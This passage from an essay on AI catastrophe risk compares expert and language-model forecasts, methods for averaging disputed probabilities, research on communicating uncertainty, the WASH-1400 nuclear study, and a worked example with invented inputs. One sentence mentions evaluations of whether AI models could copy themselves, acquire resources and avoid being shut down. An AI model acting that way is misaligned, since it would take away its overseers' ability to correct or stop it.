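This figure is approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of each expert's own product. But it suggests that changing the definition raises the same experts' estimate from 0.3% to about 15%, a factor of 50. The Delphi definition would probably raise it less, because its death threshold is a million rather than 50, and an accident that kills a million people is much less likely. Both definitions use the same $100 billion threshold.

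Some Delphi experts may also have added up many small losses. One wrote that even with precautions it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years without any single disaster. Losses from ordinary crime could also reach the threshold. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the institute's median expert expects $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. Not all of that crime involves AI, but a respondent who counts every loss in which AI plays some part will reach $100 billion quickly.

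Another Delphi expert asked whether "harm" meant all the harm from AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Vasco Grilo raised a similar point in a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), a summary of the study by one of its authors. He wondered whether the probabilities would change much if the questions covered harm from all causes. If not, AI might have become involved in everything dangerous without making the world more dangerous.

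The institute's median expert gave a 4.2% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 from any cause and 2% from AI. These figures don't show how much risk AI adds, because some AI catastrophes could replace ones that would have happened anyway, such as a war. Some panellists wrote that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it.

### Who answered, and on what form

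Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through direct invitations, colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or on a recommendation, 20% completed the survey. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey or specialise in a risk may be unusually worried. Specialists aren't always more worried, though. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns, but only 20th when specialists rated its severity.

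The institute chose its panel more broadly, with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Of the 277 experts who answered one of the panel's surveys, 60 were economists (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

An earlier tournament run by the institute shows how much estimates can depend on who makes them, even when everyone uses the same 10% definition. AI experts gave a median of 0.35% by 2030 and superforecasters gave 0.01%, a 35-fold difference. For 2100, the figures were 12% and about 2%. But in the 2026 survey, superforecasters gave the higher estimate for the smaller disaster, a 70% chance by 2050 compared with the experts' 62%.

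The answer format may have raised the Delphi figures. Experts divided 100 points among negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm. People who have to spread points over a list tend towards an even split, which here would put 20% on catastrophe. Even a single point on catastrophe is more than three times the institute's 0.3%. The format might help explain why experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions. Researchers could test this by asking half of a panel to divide points among the five levels and the other half only for a probability of catastrophe.

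The Delphi study's main figures also assume that companies and governments take no new precautions against AI risks. With "pragmatic" precautions, the figure for dangerous capabilities falls from 21.5% to 12%. The institute's 0.3% has no such condition, so it allows for whatever precautions the panel expects. This difference could account for a factor of almost two in the gap between the two figures.

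Finally, a few high answers can pull up the Delphi study's means but would hardly affect the institute's medians. The Delphi experts gave sharply different probabilities of catastrophe, so their medians may well be lower than the published means. Saeri and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can check.

The definition could explain a factor of up to 50, and the assumption about precautions a further factor of almost two. Together they could more than account for the gap, even before allowing for the choice of people, the form and the averaging. The two results are therefore compatible, but the panels may still disagree. Someone would have to ask both the same question to find out.

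### Forecasts from AI systems and a survey of researchers

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website that publishes the median forecast of four language models. AIRO uses the same 10% definition as the panel.

| AI catastrophe by | Panel's experts | AIRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The models' risk estimates are close to the experts' for 2030 but two to three times as high for later dates. They also differ from one another, with Anthropic's Opus 5 at 1.5% for 2050 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 7.5%. The estimates are not fully independent, and the models may also have been exposed to the panel's published forecasts. All four models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes them an awkward source for judging either company.

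Faster AI progress raises both the experts' and the models' estimates of the risk. The expert panel's median for 2030 is 0.08% if AI remains a capable assistant and 1% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute describes the increase from rapid progress as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Each AIRO model's estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 under the assumption that AI capabilities six months ahead would be at the high end of that model's forecast.

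AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine-learning researchers, asked about the long run instead. In the results it published in 2024, the median researcher gave about a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. That is far above the institute's 0.3% for a less extreme disaster, but the institute's experts were forecasting only a few years ahead.

Other surveys ask what researchers want. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes one in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Their answers don't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because one researcher might want to slow down at a 1% risk and another might want to continue at 10%.

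### What discussion did not change

Even people who answer the same question can disagree widely. In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute deliberately brought together "sceptics", mostly superforecasters, and "concerned" AI experts. The sceptics gave a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the concerned group gave 25%.

About two months of discussion hardly moved either group. The sceptics finished at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%, so the ratio between their estimates fell from 250 to about 170. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

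The groups' reasons help explain their disagreement. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that the concerned group pointed to more intelligent species having driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. In such arguments, differences over each step can compound. Suppose an argument for catastrophe needs five steps to hold. Someone who gives each step a 76% chance arrives at 25%, while someone who gives each step 25% arrives at 0.1%. A new fact about one step would leave most of that disagreement in place.

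Saeri and colleagues suggest that this kind of structured debate might resolve disagreements that their Delphi study could not. The institute's result gives little reason to expect debate to do this for existential risk, though it can at least show people what they disagree about.

### Two ways to average 0.1% and 25%

A funder who wants one number from these two groups has to choose how to combine them. The arithmetic mean is

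(0.1% + 25%) / 2 ≈ 12.6%.

Another common method uses *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The geometric mean of the two groups' odds is

√(0.001/0.999 × 0.25/0.75) ≈ 0.018.

Converted back to a probability, this is about 1.8%, a seventh of the arithmetic mean. With the study's final figures, the arithmetic mean is 10.1% and the other method gives 1.7%. The choice of method therefore changes the estimate far more than what the participants learned from each other.

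The arithmetic mean makes sense if one group is right and the funder can't tell which. Giving each group a 50% chance of being right produces that mean, 12.6%. A funder who gives the concerned group a 10% chance would get 2.6%.

The geometric mean makes sense if both groups have studied the same evidence and their answers are noisy readings of it, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low on the odds scale. It also gives the same result whether the funder updates the groups' estimates on new evidence before or after combining them. Suppose both groups agree that a new warning sign is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The sceptics move to 0.4% and the concerned group to 57%, and the geometric mean gives 6.8% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, the result is 29% if the funder updates first and 36% if the funder combines first.

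But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the geometric mean would fall from 1.8% to 0.06%, while the arithmetic mean would stay near 12.5%. Nobody has a track record that could show which of the sceptics' two figures is more accurate. Fouchier's estimate of once in 33 billion years had the same problem.

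For the sceptics and the concerned group, the arithmetic mean is easier to defend, because the two groups reason differently about the whole subject and don't appear to be making random errors around a common value. The choice of weights is still a judgement, so an analyst should publish both groups' figures beside the mean. An analyst who chooses the method after seeing the estimates could pick the one that gives the headline figure they prefer.

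### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability hides too much. He proposes that experts separately report the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and the strength of the evidence against one.

He illustrates this with a six-sided die. One side has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. Only one side definitely has a star, so the *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. As many as four sides could have one, so the *plausibility* is 4/6. One of the three known sides has a star, so someone who expects the hidden sides to be similar would give a probability of 1/3.

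For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1:

[C, N, I],

where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N certainty that it won't, and I ignorance. Belief is C and plausibility is C + I, which is everything the evidence has not ruled out. The probability is C / (C + N). For the die, the numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

An expert who says 25% could mean very different things.

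| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

In the top row, the expert claims to know everything relevant, as if they could see the hidden sides of the die. In the bottom row, the expert knows almost nothing and gets 25% by comparing two tiny amounts of evidence. A policymaker might respond to the first expert by preparing for the catastrophe and to the second by funding research.

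The sceptics and the concerned group could have had the same belief in catastrophe. The sceptics' 0.1% could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the concerned group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they didn't know. Lohn doesn't claim that this is what they thought. Their reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked them the extra question that would settle it.

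The proposal has two drawbacks. When ignorance is large, the probability depends on very small numbers. Changing [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] to [0.003, 0.001, 0.996] raises the probability from 25% to 75%, though few people could tell the difference between the two sets of beliefs. Plausibility can also sound alarming, because it is near 100% for almost any disaster that nobody understands. Lohn expects such figures to motivate more aggressive policies, which would be a mistake if readers took the figures for probabilities.

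Combining experts' estimates also becomes harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's probability represents ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, because each seems to add new evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest represents certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives a combined belief of 4.2%, and another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. These rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests a method that is equivalent to the geometric mean of odds when there is no ignorance. He admits that the rules can give strange results and no rule is always best.

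Analysts have much less practice with belief and plausibility than with probabilities, and they would still be asking people to quantify something unknown. A regulator who hears "between 0.1% and 99.7%" also can't work out an expected loss without making an assumption about the gap between those figures. Lohn's questions may be most useful alongside a probability, which is how he recommends using them.

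### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about the limits of AI, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished 2026) that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They think such figures make vague intuitions and fears seem as authoritative as measurements.

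Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. An analyst can count similar past events, as car insurers do with accidents, where the choice of comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. An analyst can also calculate a risk from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is to rely on personal judgement, which a sceptic has no reason to accept.

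Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on grounds of political legitimacy. Restricting the release of open AI models, for example, would disadvantage people who benefit from them. The two think a government should be able to justify such policies to the public, and that a forecaster's guess isn't enough to do so. They don't reject forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and considers it extremely valuable.

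Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting and helped create that panel, is more optimistic about forecasting unusual events. No country had ever left the euro when it seemed possible in 2015 that Greece would, but Tetlock argues that forecasters could still learn from failed negotiations, or from countries that had left other international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is much further from anything in the historical record.

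A different reply is that a government can't avoid judging the risk. If it does nothing because the probabilities are unreliable, it acts as if the risk were too small to matter. The people who bear that risk could demand a justification too. Karnofsky similarly argued that leaving a prior out of a charity estimate is itself a judgement.

A government may also not need a precise figure. Suppose a rule would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If p is the chance without the rule, the rule is worth its cost when

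0.1 × p × $100 trillion > cost.

A rule that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if p is above 0.01%, so the sceptics and the concerned group could both support it. A rule that costs $1 trillion is worthwhile only if p is above 10%. The groups disagree about that rule, and the two ways of averaging their estimates give opposite answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the one-tenth reduction is another guess. Their argument is strongest against expensive rules that depend on a single disputed probability and much weaker against cheap precautions. It doesn't apply to most uses of an estimate of a lab's net impact, because they say forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, which would include a funder or someone considering a job.

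### How the press reported the Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, and don't claim that they match how often such events would happen. They chose 10% as a convenient level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below it. They also didn't estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If 18 separate risks each had a 10% chance, that chance would be

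1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%,

but the study's categories overlap. One AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), also tells readers not to combine the figures.

Much of the coverage was more dramatic. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one in five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions", and gives the financial and social thresholds only further down. It also reports that the chances of the five worst risks stay above 10% with precautions, which is wrong for two of them. Competition between AI developers falls to 7%, and false information isn't among the risks that stay above 10%.

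The full headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) says that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but the study found an average probability of about one in five. If every expert had said 20%, the average would be the same, and all of them would think a catastrophe possible. Specialists can make a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* confused forecasts of what panellists would say with forecasts of what would happen, and the institute revised it after criticism.

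IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the full definition but mentions the study alongside an earlier estimate of about 3% for human extinction from AI this century. A reader could easily conclude that experts have become more worried, but extinction is far worse than the event in the study. The 3% also comes only from the AI experts in the institute's tournament, while the superforecasters in that tournament gave 0.38%.

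TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* calls the threshold for catastrophe "deliberately high". That is true of the threshold of a million deaths, but the financial threshold of $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, and raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* describes the threshold more carefully, putting "mass casualties or losses exceeding $100 billion" in its first sentence.

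Some of the alarm in the news coverage came from the researchers. In the press release, Neil Thompson, one of the study's authors, calls the findings "a call to arms" and compares them with the risks that society accepts from nuclear power and aviation. The paper argues that many safety frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, but one of the frameworks it cites is for dams, where a catastrophe is a much more specific event. Slattery is more cautious in MIT's own article, Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. He explains that the researchers aren't saying these things will definitely happen, only that experts think they deserve attention now.

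## How readers interpret wide ranges

Headline writers covering the 272-expert study could quote single percentages. But an estimate of a lab's net impact will often be a range that includes both benefit and harm, so readers can find whichever one they hope for in it.

In two studies reported in *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) showed people numerical ranges without making clear which values were more likely. People's worldviews and motives affected where in the range they thought the truth probably lay. The effect remained after controlling for skill with numbers and for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It became weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

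Two readers can accept the same range and still disagree about whether a lab is likely to do good. Suppose an analyst reports only that a lab's net impact is between −4 and +4. One reader assumes that +4 is the most likely value and that the probability falls steadily to zero at −4. This reader will think the lab has a 75% chance of doing good, with an average net impact of about +1.3. Another reader assumes the reverse and gets a 25% chance and an average of about −1.3. If the analyst adds that values near zero are the most likely and the two ends are equally unlikely, both readers have to change their minds or say that they disagree.

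### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Analysts may leave out a range because they fear it will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

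In the first experiment, people read about British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the number, while the sentence lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations.

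Later studies mostly found the same. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics and found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies had found no effect.

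But readers' reactions depend on the kind of uncertainty. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge made a message slightly more credible (0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect (0.12). A negative effect that small is worth accepting in order to publish the sceptics' and the concerned group's estimates of AI risk beside their average.

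People can trust a range without noticing what it implies. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, this did not clearly change how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the width with. In the BBC experiment, the article said unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and one version gave a range of 3.7% to 4.1% for the new rate. Since that range includes the old rate, a careful reader might doubt that unemployment had risen. The researchers asked readers how certain and trustworthy the figure seemed, but not whether they still believed unemployment had risen.

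The ranges in the other experiments did not include both good and bad outcomes. In one, for example, the estimated fall in unemployment was between 17,000 and 215,000, and either would be good, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a lab whose net impact could be positive or negative.

### When uncertainty weakens unwelcome evidence

van der Bles and colleagues also checked whether opinions about immigration changed how people reacted to uncertainty in migration figures. People with negative attitudes trusted the figures less, but stating the uncertainty affected them in much the same way as everyone else.

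In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) did find a difference on more divisive claims. They told 601 Americans that COVID-19 vaccines either were or were not linked to a kind of facial paralysis. In a second experiment, 1,001 Americans read that hurricanes had or had not become more frequent since 1900. Some of the messages added, in words, that the evidence was uncertain and why.

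Stating the uncertainty made people trust unwelcome evidence more and welcome evidence less. In the hurricane experiment, people whose beliefs fitted the evidence one standard deviation better trusted it about 0.5 standard deviations more when the message did not mention uncertainty, but only about 0.1 more when it did. People's beliefs also tended to move in the direction of the stated uncertainty, even away from their earlier views. For example, people who thought vaccines were safe became more likely to suspect a link when they read that the finding of no link was uncertain. The researchers found no sign that stating uncertainty made the two sides disagree more.

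This is compatible with the finding that people read ranges to suit themselves, because the two sets of experiments measured different things. Dries and colleagues gave people a claim with a clear direction and then weakened it. A reader can't easily turn "there is no link, but the evidence is limited" into strong support for a link, whereas a bare range from −4 to +4 fits either view. An analyst who thinks a lab is probably beneficial should say so and explain the doubts, because a range alone leaves readers to supply the direction.

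Ranges can also protect whoever publishes them. In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) found that decision-makers looking back at a forecast tended to assign less blame and more credibility if it had been given as a range. Stedtnitz describes a similar effect for a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. People lost less confidence in the vaccine when disappointing results still fell inside the published interval. This rewards analysts for admitting uncertainty, but also for publishing ranges so wide that no result could prove them wrong. Cooke's information score penalises such ranges, but ordinary readers have no equivalent measure.

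### Probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, gives its probability phrases fixed meanings, such as a probability above 99% for "virtually certain". The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 10,000 people in 24 countries what such phrases meant. Only 27% interpreted them as the IPCC intended, and 40% did so when they also saw the numbers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. People tended to underestimate the probabilities the IPCC meant to be high and overestimate those it meant to be low.

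Misreading a verbal probability can badly distort a judgement about rare disasters. If an analyst writes that a lab is "very unlikely" to cause a catastrophe, meaning 1%, and the reader takes this to mean 10%, the reader will overestimate the expected loss tenfold. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance, and that this vagueness lets people's attitudes influence how they interpret the word.

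Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a numerical range beside each probability phrase and to let authors narrow it when the evidence allows. If "likely" normally means 60% to 85%, they could write "likely (65%–75%)". *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) reports on a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 people in Britain, which found that some of the IPCC's terms make the public think that scientists are divided or that their predictions are implausible.

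### The Reactor Safety Study

A US government study of nuclear accidents, known by its report number, WASH-1400, shows what can happen when readers see a summary without the uncertainty. In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains that he proposed to calculate the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and combine them into an overall risk.

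The commission's own staff reviewed a draft. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing told Rasmussen that the staff found parts of the consequence calculation too optimistic but agreed that the risk was very low.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, released the final report in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC put the chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant at one in five billion per year, and claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. People quoted the report's summary extensively as evidence that reactors were extremely safe, according to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979).

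After House committee chairman Morris Udall complained about the study, especially its summary, the NRC appointed a review group led by Harold Lewis, a university professor. According to a policy statement that the NRC's chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie 1979), the group reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that their error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The data were often inadequate and some of the statistical methods were questionable. The study also could not quantify failures with a common cause, a problem that Fouchier's estimate of laboratory accidents shared.

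The group praised the study's general method but called its summary a poor description of the report. The summary did not emphasise the uncertainty enough, so readers could form a better impression of reactors than the study justified. Lewis told the NRC that the summary read as a public statement that reactors were safe and should not have been part of the report.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable. But it supported wider use of the method, and its staff could still use the estimates to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account. Some errors cancel out in a comparison. If two designs have estimated accident rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and both estimates are five times too low, the second design is still ten times safer. Similarly, an analyst who can't tell whether a lab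 is good or bad overall may still be able to tell which of two safety policies would reduce its risks more.

Some news coverage treated the decision as a rejection of the whole study. The Science News headline *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) does not distinguish between the summary, the overall estimate and the method. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* called the decision a "psychological boost" for opponents of nuclear power. Opponents had good reason to stop trusting the official reassurance, but the reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, so their review was not evidence that reactors were dangerous.

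Hendrie (1979), in *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, told Congress in February that the industry's safety record supported the NRC's approach. Commercial reactors had by then operated for about 440 reactor-years. Even if none of those years had included a serious accident, the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratories would allow a rate as high as

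3/440 ≈ 0.7% per reactor-year,

or about one accident every 150 reactor-years. So the record could rule out frequent accidents but could not confirm that they were extremely rare. The following month, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

### Two false conclusions from one range

Suppose the 90% interval for a lab's net impact runs from −4 to +2. A supporter might argue that the lab is fine because harm has not been shown, and a critic might argue that it is harmful because benefit has not been shown. Both are right about what has not been shown, but neither conclusion follows, because a lack of proof of harm or benefit is not proof that there is none.

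A failed search for harm can still be evidence against it, depending on how likely the search was to find any. Let h be the probability of harm before the search, and d the chance that the search would detect the harm if it existed. If the search never gives false alarms, the probability of harm after it finds nothing is

h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + 1 − h].

If h starts at 50%, a search that finds no harm lowers it to about 5% if the search would have detected 95% of harms, but only to 47% if it would have detected 10%.

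For AI labs, d is probably low for the effects that matter most, because nobody can observe the counterfactual and most of those effects lie in the future. This also applies to benefits such as preventing a catastrophe, so a critic can't conclude much from the lack of proof that Anthropic has made the world safer.

### Who has to prove what

Funders and regulators must decide what to do before anyone knows whether a lab does more good than harm. One way to decide is to assign a *burden of proof*, which determines who has to provide the evidence and what happens if they can't. Regulators usually require a drug company to show that a new medicine is safe and effective, while criminal courts require the prosecution to prove guilt. If a lab's estimated net impact ranged from −4 to +2, a regulator would restrict it under the rule for new medicines but leave it alone under the rule for criminal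 trials.

A simple model shows where the choice comes in. Let p be the probability that a lab is harmful, A the loss from restricting a lab that would have done good, and B the loss from leaving a harmful one alone. Restricting the lab has the lower expected loss if

p × B > (1 − p) × A,

which is the same as

p > A / (A + B).

If restricting a good lab and leaving a harmful one alone are equally bad mistakes, the regulator should restrict the lab when p, the probability that it is harmful, is above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if leaving a harmful lab alone is nine times as bad, and rises to 90% if restricting a good one is nine times as bad. Two regulators who agree that p is 40% can therefore make opposite decisions without either misreading the evidence.

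The Rotman Institute of Philosophy's *Alternatives to Antagonism* discusses this problem using the philosopher Heather Douglas's account of *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on limited evidence. Deciding how much evidence is enough requires judging which error would be worse.

An analyst can't calculate an expected value from the range alone, even if it includes the size of the possible gains and losses. To put cured diseases, lost jobs and a small chance of human extinction on one scale, the analyst must first decide how much each matters, and whether a risk counts for more if the people who bear it never agreed to it. These questions would remain even if more evidence changed p or narrowed the range.

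*Alternatives to Antagonism* also argues that when no set of choices is clearly best, people's motives can lead them to different conclusions without any flaw in their reasoning. Motives can affect the threshold in this way, but a reader who changes p because they prefer one answer is making a mistake about the facts. To tell the two apart, an analyst could ask a supporter and a critic for p and their thresholds separately. If both put p at 40%, their disagreement is about values, whereas estimates of 10% and 70% show a disagreement about the facts. The analyst could also ask whether they would apply the same threshold to a rival lab.

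### One estimate in five formats

The format can also influence a reader's conclusion. Suppose a model gives 20 equally likely outcomes for a lab, of which 12 are gains that average 1 and 8 are losses that average 2. The table shows how an analyst could report these outcomes.

| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Verbal summary | Probably beneficial, but uncertain |
| Chance of each sign | 60% chance of benefit, 40% chance of harm |
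| Median with range | +0.5 (90% interval −4 to +2) |
| Mean with range | −0.2 (90% interval −4 to +2) |
| Full distribution | 10% chance of a loss of 4 or more, 30% of a smaller loss, 30% of a gain of 0.5, 30% of a gain of 1 or more |

All five are accurate, but the first three make the lab look good and the fourth makes it look bad. Experiments support the verbal summary least, because people interpret probability words very differently and explicit verbal statements of uncertainty reduce trust the most.

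A central number with a range has the best record of keeping readers' trust. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues tested eight versions of a news story about unemployment. A range beside the central number did not significantly reduce trust in the figure. Giving a range without a central number and writing "±99,000" each reduced it by about 0.35 standard deviations, although "±" had no clear effect in their later experiment on migration. However, a range leaves readers to guess which values inside it are likely, and their wishes can influence that guess.

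A full distribution removes that guesswork. This format has indirect support from the finding that people's motives had less influence once they knew the correct interpretation, although a chart is only one way to make the interpretation clear. An analyst could draw 20 dots along a scale, one for each outcome, so that a reader can count the eight losses and see that two are very large.

The experiments described here did not test a format that gives the probabilities of positive and negative net impact. This format directly answers whether the lab is more likely to do good or harm, and it avoids vague words, but it doesn't show that the losses in this example are twice as large as the gains. Adding the average sizes of the gains and losses would fix that.

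Most people will see only a short extract of the report. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) found that messages expressing uncertainty spread less widely online. The summary of WASH-1400 reached many people but left out the uncertainty in the main report. An analyst can reduce this problem by giving the chance and average size of both the benefit and the harm in one sentence, such as "The lab has a 60% chance of a benefit averaging 1 and a 40% chance of a harm averaging 2."

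## A worked estimate of one lab's net impact

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how an imaginary AI lab changes the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, compared with a world where nobody founded it. Every input is invented, so the result is not evidence about any real company.

"Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys. The analyst measures the lab's net impact in percentage points and counts a fall in risk as positive:

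net = S + P − M × r.

| Input | What it stands for | 90% interval | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Risk removed by the lab's safety research | 0.02 to 1.0 points | 0.141 | 0.287 |
| P | Risk removed by its influence on rivals and policy | −0.3 to 0.5 points | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| M | Months by which it brings dangerous AI forward | 0.5 to 12 months | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| r | Risk added by each of those months | 0.01 to 0.3 points | 0.055 | 0.093 |

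P can be negative because a lab may lobby against useful rules or push its rivals to cut corners. If the lab also makes its rivals work faster, that effect belongs in M, and including it in P as well would count the same harm twice.

P has a normal distribution. S, M and r have lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. A lognormal distribution suits quantities that can't fall below zero but might be very large. At first, the analyst treats all four inputs as independent.

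### From intervals to an expected value

The median of a lognormal distribution is the geometric mean of the two ends of its 90% interval. For S, that is √(0.02 × 1.0) ≈ 0.141. The ends lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle on the logarithmic scale, so the standard deviation on that scale is

σ = ln(1.0 / 0.02) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 1.19.

The mean is then

median × e^(σ²/2) = 0.141 × e^0.707 ≈ 0.287.

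The mean is twice the median because a few very high values pull it up. The same steps give a σ of 0.97 and a mean of 3.9 months for M, and a σ of 1.03 and a mean of 0.093 points for r. P's distribution is symmetrical, so its mean is the midpoint of its interval, 0.1.

For independent inputs, the mean of M × r is the product of the two means, about 0.365. The expected net impact is therefore

0.287 + 0.1 − 0.365 ≈ +0.02 points.

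An analyst who used only the medians would get 0.141 + 0.1 − 0.134 ≈ +0.11, about five times as much. The medians leave out the small chance that the lab brought AI forward by many months and that each month was very dangerous.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives another example of how far medians and means can diverge. Its model is based on an earlier report by Carlsmith, who multiplied six probabilities and got a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe. Adding uncertainty to each probability lowered the median result to about 0.75% but hardly changed the mean, so someone who looked only at the median would conclude that being less certain about the probabilities makes a catastrophe less likely.

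To find the spread of the net impact, the analyst adds the variances of S, M × r and P. A lognormal input has a variance of mean² × (e^(σ²) − 1), which is 0.256 for S. The variance of M × r is 0.854 and that of P is 0.059. The total is 1.17, so the standard deviation is about 1.1 points, about fifty times the expected value.

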